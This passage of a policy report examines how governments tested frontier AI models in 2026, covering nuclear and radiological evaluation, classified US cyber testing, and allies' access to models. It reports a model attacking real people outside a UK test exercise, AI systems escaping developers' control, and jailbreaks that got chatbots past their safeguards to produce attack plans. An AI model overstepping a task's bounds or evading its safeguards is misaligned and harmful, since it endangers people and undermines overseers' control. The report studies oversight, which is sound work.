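Smaller developers have fewer contacts in government. Zhang and Henderson think informal conversations with the government may work for a handful of large companies, but others need a clear process and clear thresholds for when a model raises questions about nuclear secrets. They consider this most urgent for models whose weights anyone can download. If users can extract Restricted Data from such a model, the weights themselves might be "born secret", and the developer could not recall them. The NNSA could download and test the public weights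 without the developer's permission, but too late to prevent their release.

### Radiological devices

The best-known radiological device is the "dirty bomb", an ordinary explosive that scatters radioactive material. Secrecy hinders testing much less for radiological devices than for nuclear weapons.

Restricted Data concerns atomic weapons and special nuclear material, so it doesn't cover most radioactive sources in hospitals and industry. Details of how particular sites guard these sources may be sensitive, but a tester can ask most of the important questions without a clearance.

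OpenAI's set of 87 questions supports this. Only two of the topics it lists, enrichment and improvised nuclear devices, are specific to nuclear explosives. Most of the others concern radiation exposure, dispersal devices, sabotage, and ways to obtain radioactive material. One researcher wrote all the questions without using classified information. Updating such a set for current models would cost a modest amount, so neither money nor clearances can easily explain a lack of radiological tests.

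OpenAI's published reasons for treating nuclear and radiological risks differently from biological ones fit nuclear weapons much better than radiological weapons. OpenAI mentions classified information, fissile material, specialised equipment and ballistics, but a dirty bomb requires neither fissile material nor a secret design.

A better reason might be that a radiological attack would do less damage. A dirty bomb would probably kill few people at once, and most of the cost would come from evacuation and cleanup. The attack might well fall short of the standard in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

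The company's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets a much lower threshold: more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Contamination in the centre of a large city could plausibly cost $1 billion. The case for testing radiological risks therefore depends heavily on which of the company's two thresholds applies.

Developers have at least started to study nuclear and radiological threats together. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* covers both, including attacks on places that process radioactive material. It aims to develop a shared understanding of threats and tests, but it does not show how dangerous any particular model is.

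### Whether scarce material justifies light testing

Testing AI models only lightly for nuclear weapons risks might be the right choice even if secrecy were no obstacle. After workshops with nuclear security experts in 2025, the Frontier Model Forum concluded in its *Research Update* (2026) that an attacker's main difficulty is getting high-quality nuclear material, not dangerous knowledge. It suggested that testing and strengthening security at nuclear sites may be a better focus than testing AI models.

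The forum's members are AI developers, who would have to arrange any extra tests, but there is some historical support for their argument. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a physics undergraduate at Princeton, designed an atomic bomb on paper using only public information. If a student could do that without a chatbot, a chatbot may not add much. However, nobody built the bomb, so Phillips did not show that his design worked.

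OpenAI's reasoning is slightly different: it argues that nuclear material is hard to get, but also that the knowledge needed for a working weapon is extensive and classified. If public knowledge is enough to design a weapon, an unclassified test can cover most of what matters, and OpenAI has less reason to wait for classified access. But if the classified knowledge is essential, a model that could work it out would remove a real barrier, so a classified test would be valuable.

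The scarcity of material limits how much danger a model's help can add. As an invented example, suppose a group has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting enough material and, if it succeeds, a 10% chance of building a working weapon. Its overall chance is 1 in 10,000. If a model raises the chance of building the weapon from 10% to 40%, the overall chance rises to 4 in 10,000, an increase of 0.03 percentage points. If the group had a 10% chance of getting the material, the same help would add 3 percentage points.

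Scarcity therefore makes the model's contribution a hundred times smaller in this example, which is a good reason to test biology first. But the model has still made a nuclear attack four times as likely. Whether a test is worthwhile depends on its cost, the small probability of an attack, and the harm a nuclear explosion would do.

The example also assumes that the model doesn't help the group get the material. If it doubled the group's chance of getting it too, the attack would be eight times as likely as before. The experts at the forum's workshops took this possibility seriously, and named the theft of material that could be used in a weapon as one of the two most severe outcomes. The other was sabotage of a nuclear site that releases a great deal of radiation. Sabotage requires neither a weapon design nor stolen material.

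The forum describes three ways a model might help with theft or sabotage. The model could combine scattered public information to find weak points in a site's security. It could help plan an attack and compare versions of the plan. It could also write convincing messages to deceive staff, or identify insiders who might help. Nuclear sites have long published a lot about their operations, which was safer when an attacker had to request documents and read them one by one.

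None of these abilities is specific to nuclear sites, so tests of hacking, manipulation and attack planning already provide some evidence about them. *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026) reports that federal investigators used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to develop detailed attack plans, despite the chatbots' safeguards. An attacker with such a plan would still have to get past guards, fences, alarms and isolated control systems. Nuclear sites use several independent layers of protection so that no single failure lets an attacker in.

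The forum says that studying the security of sites and materials avoids the need for highly classified information about weapons, but acknowledges that information about a site's weaknesses is often sensitive or classified, which makes good tests hard to design. One solution might be to test models on an invented nuclear site, much as cyber testers use practice networks. People who know real sites would have to help design it, but they could leave out details that would help an attacker.

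The argument from scarcity also applies mainly to terrorists and other small groups. A government with its own reactors or enrichment plants may already have nuclear material or be able to make it. It may still lack engineering knowledge, and a capable model could save it years of work. Private developers can't judge this risk well because they don't know the secrets of weapon design or how far a particular country has got. The NNSA can judge it much better, so its tests are more useful than another set of public questions, even if few of the results ever become public.

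## The move of US cyber testing into classified channels

In June 2026 the US government decided to do its own cyber testing of AI models in classified channels. Cyber testing had begun in the open, and developers and UK AISI published many of their methods and scores. By contrast, nuclear weapons information was secret long before anyone tested an AI model on it.

### What the executive order provides

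President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, and its text appeared in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave three departments 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models:

- the Treasury;
- the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department), acting through the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's secret networks;
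- Homeland Security, acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA.

They must consult several other officials, including the director of NIST, CAISI's parent agency. The order does not mention CAISI itself.

A model becomes a "covered frontier model" when the NSA's director, after consulting other officials, determines that its hacking ability passes a certain threshold. The order doesn't define the term further, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out. Because the threshold is classified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), outsiders must rely on the NSA's determination to know which models are covered.

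The departments also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model it is building would be covered, and can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners". The developer can work with the government to choose these partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Because the partners receive the model before the public does, the government could see it more than 30 days before its public release.

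The order rules out any compulsory licence or approval for new models. However, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, a law firm's briefing by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, warns that companies that decline to take part could be at a disadvantage when they seek government contracts or early access to other developers' models. The government can also act outside the framework. By early July it had used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and had delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

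### What Memorandum 11 changes

On 5 June Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11 (2026), which is mainly about how the military and intelligence agencies use AI. It replaced a Biden-era memorandum, NSM-25. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift from prioritizing cautious governance to prioritizing fast adoption.

Two of its deadlines concern testing, according to Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026). By October, the agencies had to set up a partnership with AI companies that includes joint red-teaming, and to develop standard methods for testing the AI systems that national security agencies use. Those methods should show whether a system works reliably for an analyst or a soldier but, unlike dangerous-capability tests, reveal little about how much it would help an attacker. The joint red-teaming is more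 relevant to that risk and could cover any risk domain, but much of it would probably require security clearance.

In 2024, NSM-25 directed the NSA to develop classified cyber testing and the Department of Energy to develop tests for nuclear and radiological risks. The June 2026 order went further by using a classified test to determine which models the government would ask to see early. Within days of the order, CAISI stopped publishing its reports on models.

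### The halt to CAISI's reports

CAISI had published relatively little, and its best-known reports were about Chinese models. An evaluation it released in September 2025 found serious security weaknesses in several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A report on DeepSeek V4 Pro followed on 1 May 2026. NIST also lists a joint exercise with UK AISI among the centre's public work.

On 9 June the *Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies implemented the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. In May CAISI had already taken down its announcement of testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI shortly after posting it. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that CAISI did so on instructions while the White House was working on the order.

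The testing continued, according to two people who spoke to Transformer. Unpublished tests can still protect the public if somebody acts on the results, but CAISI's seem to have had little influence. The centre apparently tested Anthropic's model a few days before the government blocked it, yet the decision depended mostly on a struggle among presidential advisers. Transformer found that the system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable list weaknesses discovered by UK AISI but none discovered by CAISI. CAISI may have found some that the developers did not or could not publish.

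Senator Ted Budd (2026), a Republican from North Carolina, objected in a letter to two White House officials on 26 June. He praised the NSA's expertise and wanted CAISI to work alongside it and publish CAISI's research "to the extent possible". He did not ask the administration to give up classified testing. He argued that outside researchers build on CAISI's findings and that businesses use them to avoid unsafe Chinese models.

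The second argument is hard to rebut, because anyone can download and test DeepSeek's models. A report on their weaknesses therefore reveals little that a foreign government could not find out itself.

### What has happened since August

The White House says it finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline. Officials went through it with companies on 4 August but did not plan to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The order does not classify the framework. A White House official told Axios that the government would not necessarily "broadcast" unclassified material to everyone.

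Much of what outsiders can't see is therefore not officially secret.

| Item | Status | Who can see it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cyber tests and their methods | Classified | Cleared officials, and others as the agencies see fit |
| Threshold for a covered model | Classified | Cleared officials, and others as the agencies see fit |
| Voluntary framework | Unclassified but unpublished | Participating companies |
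| Names of participating companies and trusted partners | Mostly undisclosed | The government and those involved |
| CAISI's reports on models | Paused in June | The government, and perhaps the developer |

On 1 September the non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the framework's text, its legal authority and the names of the participating companies, as it explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The government produced 132 pages within two weeks, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that officials had blacked out nearly everything of interest.

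The White House removed one CAISI director in April after four days in the job, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in August after about three months, according to The Next Web's *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*. At the end of September, Trump made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI, as Compton (2026) reports in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

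*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article of 8 November carried by ABC News, reports that the centre had stopped publishing its research and still had no permanent director. Officials there had also begun reporting informally to a White House office. Critics fear this could let politics influence the findings, while others hope it will bring the centre more prominence and money.

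The centre still publishes some material. NIST has released its draft guide to evaluating uplift, which is open for comment until 22 February 2027, and a set of practices for responding to incidents when AI systems are trained or tested. NIST's news list also has an item on GLM-5.3, a model the Chinese company Z.ai released on 14 August. If this is an evaluation like those of DeepSeek, the centre has started reporting on Chinese models again. None of these items gives the government's findings on a new American model, so the pause seems to have lasted longest for the models the order mainly concerns.

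### The case for secrecy

Publishing a good hacking test can be dangerous. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, opposes the order but accepts that a classified benchmark keeps adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and can't detect. Some tests might also use unpatched software flaws, and publishing those would give attackers working methods and targets.

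Secrecy also keeps a test useful for longer. If the questions circulate widely, models may learn them in training and then score well without the ability the test is meant to measure. Max Fenkell of Scale, the company that supplied testers for OpenAI's nuclear evaluation, told FedScoop in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) that governments need tests no model has seen.

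The NSA attacks and defends real networks, so it probably also knows better than public testers which steps of an attack are hard. It can use that knowledge to build a more realistic test than UK AISI's practice networks, which have no active defenders.

These are good reasons to keep test questions, flaws and methods secret, but not to hide everything in the table. Publishing the names of participating companies or the rules for protecting a developer's intellectual property would not show anyone how to attack a network. Scores are a harder case, because a foreign government might learn from a high score which model is worth stealing, but developers already publish detailed cyber scores for their own models.

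### The case against secrecy

Outsiders can't correct mistakes in a test they can't see, and a badly chosen token budget could be a large mistake. UK AISI estimates that the best models can complete 2-hour hacking tasks on a small budget and 14-hour tasks on a larger one. If the secret threshold were 8 hours, whether the government asked to see those models early would depend on the budget. When UK AISI publishes its budgets, other researchers can object to them, but only people with access could tell whether the NSA had chosen its budgets well.

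Hickok notes that the order does not require an unclassified summary for Congress or give a role to GAO, Congress's audit office. Before Trump signed the order, Devin Lynch, a former White House cyber official, argued that a capability test is only as good as its assumptions about attackers. He wrote on LinkedIn that CAISI would need to publish what it was testing for, Cybersecurity Dive reports.

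Secrecy also reduces the number of people who can help. Levi and colleagues advise developers to consider getting security clearances for the staff who will deal with the classified tests. Contractors wait an average of 243 days for a Top Secret clearance, about eight times the government's 30-day access period, so a developer with no cleared staff when its model is ready will not get them in time for the review. Even if a developer has some cleared staff, the engineers who could fix a problem may not be allowed to read about it.

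The government is also short of people. The order relies partly on the US Tech Force, a recruitment programme launched in December 2025, to hire cybersecurity specialists. By June the programme had hired only ten people in total, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

These burdens are heaviest for small developers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework, but a company that officials did not brief has to decide whether to join without knowing the terms, as Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* points out. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that critics worry the government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start.

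Outside researchers also lose a baseline for comparing models, although the loss is much smaller than in nuclear testing. Hacking has no equivalent of Restricted Data, and the order classifies only the government's own process. Private testers can still write hacking tasks, grade models on them and publish the results. Anthropic released its cyber scores for Claude Opus 5 seven weeks after the order, and UK AISI has continued to publish. But developers choose which tests to report on their own models, and the US government no longer publishes results from running rival companies' models through the same tests.

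The government could allow some public checking while keeping dangerous material secret. It could publish each model's overall result, the computing budget and a general description of the tasks, but classify the tasks themselves. Anyone could then compare the results with public tests and ask about any discrepancies. Cleared staff at Congress or GAO could examine the classified material.

### What the order does to other domains

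Choosing cyber fits the view that testing follows risk, but the order bases early access on hacking ability alone. It would not cover a model that was unusually helpful with biological weapons but only average at hacking. CAISI could still test such a model before launch if it came from one of the five developers that have agreements with the centre. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that these include updated agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

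Chemistry testing has made visible gains since June. On 28 October Scale released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that it developed with the centre, and reported results for about 30 leading models. The models answered about 50% of the questions correctly on average, and the best models about 67%. Models often answered even when they recognised that a question could have a harmful use. Scale published the scores but withholds the test data so that developers can't train models on it, and the government could do much the same for cyber.

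The order did not prompt DualChem, because Scale and the centre announced their partnership in February 2025, 16 months before the order. Scale had asked which areas of national security to start with, and the government chose chemistry. The test only partly makes up for the lack of chemical weapons questions in developers' evaluations, because it focuses much less on explicit requests for weapons than on ambiguous questions, such as how to carry out a synthesis that could produce either a useful or a harmful substance.

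There is no public sign that the government has changed how much it tests for biological risks. But the pause applied to CAISI's reports on models in general, so any biological findings in them also went unpublished, even though the order concerns only hacking. The draft guide on uplift may help other testers run better trials, but it contains no results for particular models.

Testing AI models for nuclear risks was already classified and depends on the Department of Energy. According to the Congressional Research Service, NSPM-11 directs the department, along with defence and intelligence agencies, to help developers protect their data centres and models, possibly through joint testing. That work is meant to keep attackers away from the models and would not show whether a model could help someone build a nuclear bomb.

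Testing for loss of control has benefited least from this move. The order does not mention loss of control, and the Congressional Research Service sees an apparent shift in federal policy from AI safety to security. In September, after reports of AI systems escaping their developers' control, Trump asked companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. As of early November, the administration had not said how it would check whether companies were policing themselves, according to ABC News.

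## Unequal access to models and classified testing among allied governments

American officials had access to models for testing in 2026, even when they told the public little about them. Allied governments need a developer's permission to test the same models before release, and that year they increasingly needed the US government's permission too. In September, UK AISI had the staff, money and methods to test Claude Mythos 5.1 but did not receive the model before launch.

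### Three things a government may lack

A government that wants to test an American model may lack access to the model, the secret knowledge needed to test it properly, or the results of another government's tests, and different rules apply to each.

No treaty obliges a company to give its model to a foreign government. UK AISI relies on voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, according to CEPA, a think tank in Washington. The EU can demand access by law, though only to some models. The US government can obstruct both kinds of access with export controls, which restrict what American companies may supply to foreigners.

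Classified knowledge is harder to share, especially about nuclear weapons. The US Atomic Energy Act lets the government share information about weapon design only under a formal agreement with a country that has already made substantial progress on its own nuclear weapons. Britain qualifies, and the two countries have exchanged such information under their Mutual Defence Agreement since 1958. But the agreement supports the two countries' defence programmes, and it does not automatically entitle UK AISI, a civilian body, to the questions that the NNSA put to Claude.

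Other allies get much less. A 1964 agreement lets the United States share some atomic information with NATO members, including Canada and Germany, for purposes such as defence planning and training, but not information on weapon design. Japan is not a NATO member. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also forbids the United States from helping any country without nuclear weapons to make them. A realistic set of questions on weapon design could provide such help, so these governments could not expect to receive one even if they had access to every American model.

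Some allies can share cyber secrets more easily. The UKUSA agreement of 1946, originally between Britain and the United States, grew into the Five Eyes intelligence partnership, which also includes Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The agreement covers intelligence from foreign communications, so the NSA already has a secure way to discuss its hacking tests with these partners. Whether it does so is not public, and the agreement has no provisions on models that belong to private companies.

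No general treaty gives a government the right to see another's test results. The EU and Japan have each had an agreement with the United States since 2007 on protecting classified information. These agreements set rules for guarding shared secrets, but don't oblige anyone to share them. Intelligence partners also normally need the consent of the country that supplied a secret before they pass it on, so if the NSA gave Britain a classified test result, Britain would normally need US consent to forward it to Germany.

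### From the April tests to the June suspension

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and limited it to selected partners because of its hacking ability. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that 12 American technology companies and about 40 other organisations received it. UK AISI tested it and published an assessment within a week. The model completed the institute's 32-step simulated attack in three of ten attempts, but the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

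CEPA describes UK AISI as the only non-American body that received the model to judge its safety. Politico asked eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe about their contacts with Anthropic, and only Germany's BSI confirmed that it was in talks. The BSI learned something about how the model worked from those talks but could not run tests on it.

EU institutions were in much the same position. On 6 May, Lucilla Sioli, director of the European Commission's AI Office, told the European Parliament that discussions with Anthropic had not produced access (LaCasse, *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). That month, OpenAI offered the Commission access to its own cyber model. The Commission warned that, if necessary, it would obtain Mythos once its enforcement powers began in August.

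In early June Anthropic agreed to give its next model, Mythos 5, to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. But on 12 June, three days after the public launch of Claude Fable 5, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an export-control directive. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that the directive required the company to cut off every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

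Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* traces the directive to a jailbreak, a set of prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards and might have let users get help with cyberattacks. Anthropic later found that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration attack. The company stood to benefit from that finding, but if it is right, attackers could get most of what the suspension denied them elsewhere. More than 100 American and allied cyber experts publicly asked the government to lift the restrictions.

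The suspension was short. A limited group of approved US government bodies and partner companies regained access to Mythos 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day with stronger safeguards. The British were not without access for long either. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an incident in UK AISI's cyber tests of Mythos 5 that July, in which the model tried to attack real people outside the exercise.

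The US government continued to influence who received new models. In late June it asked OpenAI to limit its next release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that this was not the company's preferred long-term arrangement. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reports that CNBC's sources said in July that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for their lists of early partners, although the White House called participation voluntary.

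### The September hold and its reversal

The Five Eyes countries' home affairs and security ministers met in Sydney on 25 and 26 August. Their communiqué, *Five Country Ministerial 2026* (Australian Department of Home Affairs, 2026), commits them to work with industry on "timely access to frontier models", but gives no deadline and names no testing body. The stated purposes are secure innovation and cyber security, so a government could meet this commitment by giving its network defenders a model without letting anyone test it for biological risks. The ministers also discussed which features of a model might call for more government scrutiny.

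Six days later, on 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without giving it to UK AISI first. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* says, citing the *Financial Times*, that this was the first major model kept from the institute before launch, and that comparable American organisations had received it. Anthropic gave no public reason at the time.

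Around the same time, UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, as the British government pointed out in IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. GPT-6 Astra and Mythos 5.1 were both among the most capable models of their time, and the institute had the same budget and staff for both, which suggests that permission determined which one it tested.

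ENISA received Mythos 5 that month, three months after the first partners. A Commission spokesman confirmed on 10 September that the agency was testing it and had already received GPT-6 Astra, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). ENISA did not have Mythos 5.1, according to press reports including Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026), which draws on news agencies. The reports are credible because Anthropic announced that only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1.

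On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, says the request covers these three models. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, notes that a British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg.

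The hold did not last. On 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that, after work with the US government, UK AISI would keep its access to models before release. Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, reports that Narayan was "very confident" about the latest models. Narayan added that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

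A later Anthropic release suggests that the access was real. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic launched Mythos 5.2 on 9 November and that its system card has a section on UK AISI's testing. The commentary appeared two days after the launch, too soon for the institute to have run and written up serious tests in that time, so it almost certainly had the model beforehand. The section is in the chapter on alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developer intends. It is therefore good evidence that testing for loss of control resumed, but weaker evidence about biological and cyber testing.

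No comparable public evidence indicates that ENISA had early access to Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations to apply for access to Mythos if they work on beneficial uses in cybersecurity or biomedical research. That route suits defenders and scientists better than a government that wants to test how dangerous the model is.

### What each government can test

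Any government can buy access to a public model or download one with open weights. How much it can learn from testing a public model depends on the risk domain. A government that has only Fable, the version of Mythos with stricter safeguards, can still study manipulation and much of loss-of-control risk. In biology and cyber, its tests will often measure the filters rather than the model's underlying capabilities.

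The table compares five governments, counting the EU as one.

| Government | Early or restricted access in 2026 | Power to demand a model | What it can test in practice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United Kingdom | Mythos Preview, GPT-6 Astra and, almost certainly, Mythos 5.2; reportedly not Mythos 5.1 or Claude Opus 5.5 | None | Cyber, chemical, biological and loss of control in depth |
| European Union | Mythos 5 after three months; GPT-6 Astra | Yes, for models on the EU market | Cyber now; a wider range if it uses its powers |
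| Canada | None publicly known | None | Most domains on public and open-weight models |
| Japan | None publicly known | None | Most domains on public and open-weight models |
| Kenya | None publicly known | None | Fraud and local-language risks, usually with partners |

Britain has the widest coverage. CEPA reports that UK AISI has evaluated more than 30 frontier models. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, the institute found more than a dozen weaknesses that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them. Britain also has its own nuclear weapons scientists, who could in principle write classified test questions without American help. No published result shows that they have tested a frontier model. To do so, they would need the developer to let them run it on a secure system.

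The EU has the strongest legal position. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, mainly through the AI Office. Article 91 lets it demand documents and other information. Under Article 92 it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so when the documents are not enough to judge whether a company has obeyed the law, or when it is investigating a risk serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. For these evaluations it can demand access to the model, including its source code. A company that refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

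These powers suit models already on sale better than models about to launch. The Act generally doesn't cover research and development before a model reaches the EU market, the stage at which UK AISI does its most useful work. Laura Caroli, who helped draft the Act, told Politico that Mythos Preview escaped binding obligations because Anthropic had not put it on the market. But EU guidelines treat a company's internal use of a model as placing it on the market if that use is essential to a service in the EU or affects people's rights there. The Commission could also argue that selling Fable in Europe brings the underlying model, and so Mythos, under the Act.

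A US export order would test that argument. A developer that received a European demand for a model and an American ban on supplying it would have to break one of the two laws or withdraw the model from Europe. The threat of EU enforcement may still have helped ENISA get Mythos 5, which it received five weeks after the enforcement powers began. But Anthropic had agreed to provide the model in June, and the export controls intervened, so the timing does not show that the law was why ENISA got it.

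ENISA's access also covers a narrow field, since it is a cybersecurity agency and is interested in Mythos 5 largely for finding weak points in software. The AI Office has a much broader remit, and the code of practice that most large developers have signed covers CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The public record confirms access for cyber testing, but there is far less evidence that EU officials have tested restricted models in the other three areas.

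Canada's close alliances do not guarantee it access to unreleased models. Canada belongs to Five Eyes and NATO, has an AI safety institute, and runs a high-security laboratory for dangerous pathogens in Winnipeg. Its cyber intelligence agency works with the NSA. But a proposed AI law lapsed in 2025, so the government cannot demand access to a model as the European Commission can. Canada probably has enough specialists to run useful cyber and biological tests, but they would be testing models that anyone can obtain.

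Japan has similar access to models but less access to secrets, because it is outside Five Eyes. It leads a G7 project on AI safety, which gives it influence over methods. Its 2025 AI law relies on companies' cooperation and sets no fines. Japan also has leverage through its role in the semiconductor industry. The German Marshall Fund lists it with Germany, the Netherlands and South Korea among the countries that supply crucial parts of that industry. American export controls on AI would work badly without these countries.

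Kenya was a founding member of the international network of AI safety institutes, launched in 2024, but membership did not give it access to models, and its only known role in joint testing was preparing tasks. With enough computing power, it could run open-weight models itself. Testing them would cover some of its most immediate concerns, such as fraud in Kiswahili, but would reveal little about the newest American models.

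### Reasons for restricting access, and the replies

The official American reason is security. A senior official told Politico that the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before companies shared new models with partners. A head start helps when a model can find unknown flaws in widely used software, because defenders need time to fix them before more people can use it to look for them.

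But a foreign testing institute adds only a few dozen vetted users, and it normally uses the model on the developer's computers, so the weights stay there. Hospitals and banks in allied countries also run much of the same software as American ones. A delay that protects US systems leaves allied ones exposed for longer and postpones any discoveries by foreign testers that would help both.

Consecutive reviews also use up scarce time. If a developer finishes a model 40 days before launch and the US government takes 30 of them, an ally has 10 days left, which is too short to design new tests or repeat failed ones. If both governments tested at the same time, each could have 30 days or more. The White House could still ask the allied testers to keep any flaws secret until American defenders had fixed them.

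The same official gave a second reason: "Because they're American companies". This reason concerns control more than risk. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, expects it to become more important because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. A British-led network that tests American models can then look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. He considers any UK strategy that relies on UK AISI for more than two years "unserious".

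Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and said that UK AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. If he is right, keeping new models from the British excludes the civilian institute with more capacity. The NSA's classified tests make up for some of the lost testing in cyber but much less in biology or loss of control, so a restriction justified by hacking risks reduces testing in domains that have little to do with hacking.

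RUSI reports that developers hesitate to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator and could use what it finds against them. UK AISI has no such power, which probably makes companies more willing to cooperate. But Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, argues that an institute relying on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing compulsory. Both points can be true, because companies have more reason to be open with a body that can't punish them but can also refuse it more easily.

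Preston Byrne, an American lawyer, blamed Britain's regulation of online speech and suggested that Britain might get earlier access if it changed those rules. Some people in Washington may think this way, but the speech rules do not affect whether British testers can find a flaw in a model.

When the Mythos 5.1 story broke, the Next Web noted that withholding one model might be a one-off decision. UK AISI had just tested GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic had given the institute Mythos Preview in April. The article suggested that Mythos 5.1 would look like an exception if the institute received Anthropic's next frontier model before release.

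Anthropic's next launch, Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, failed that check. Kelly describes it as the second time in a month that the company declined to submit a model to UK AISI. Anthropic was not acting alone, since the White House's request also covered OpenAI and the official called it "our policy with every new frontier model". As described, the policy puts the US review first but does not permanently exclude Britain. It could even fit the case of GPT-6 Astra, if American officials had finished reviewing that model before the British began. The reversal in October and the tests of Mythos 5.2 show that the hold was temporary. The US government probably had a policy and relaxed it under pressure, so it could tighten it again without any new law.

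### Joint testing and shared results

Governments without early access could rely on those that have it to share methods, test models jointly, or exchange results. Sharing methods is much the easiest. UK AISI publishes its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use. Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, promised in April to publish best practice on evaluations, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*. Good methods let Canada or Kenya test an open-weight model properly, but these countries would still need access to test a restricted one.

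Joint testing has worked when every participant could use the model. In late 2024 the British and American institutes tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release and published the results, which covered biological and cyber abilities. Members of the wider network have run exercises on language, fraud and cyber tasks. Those exercises were mainly meant to improve methods, so they show that institutes can agree on how to test, but give little evidence that ten governments could examine a dangerous new model in the weeks before launch.

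Britain and Australia went further in May 2026. MLex's *UK, Australia announce AI security partnership* (2026) reports that their institutes will share information on advanced AI, work together on tests and exchange staff. Staff exchanges may matter most, because an Australian working inside UK AISI could learn from tests that Australia cannot run. ADS's *UK and Australia pact to address fast-moving AI security risks* (2026) describes the partnership as a memorandum of understanding, which governments normally use for political commitments that no court enforces. Britain would probably also need a developer's consent before sharing confidential details of an unreleased model.

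Relying on Britain creates a further risk. If Australia, Canada and Japan all depended on UK AISI's results, one American request to withhold a model from UK AISI would leave all of them without an assessment. The September hold would then have affected four governments instead of one. Giving several institutes direct access would be safer, though developers would have to work with more testers and leaks would be more likely.

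How well shared results work depends on the domain:

- Loss of control is the easiest, because most of the tests need no state secrets and a summary is useful to any government.
- Cyber results can travel if testers remove unrepaired flaws and working attacks. A government will still want to know how a model performs against its own networks.
- Chemical and biological results need more care, but testers can share overall scores and the weaknesses they found in safeguards without giving the dangerous answers.
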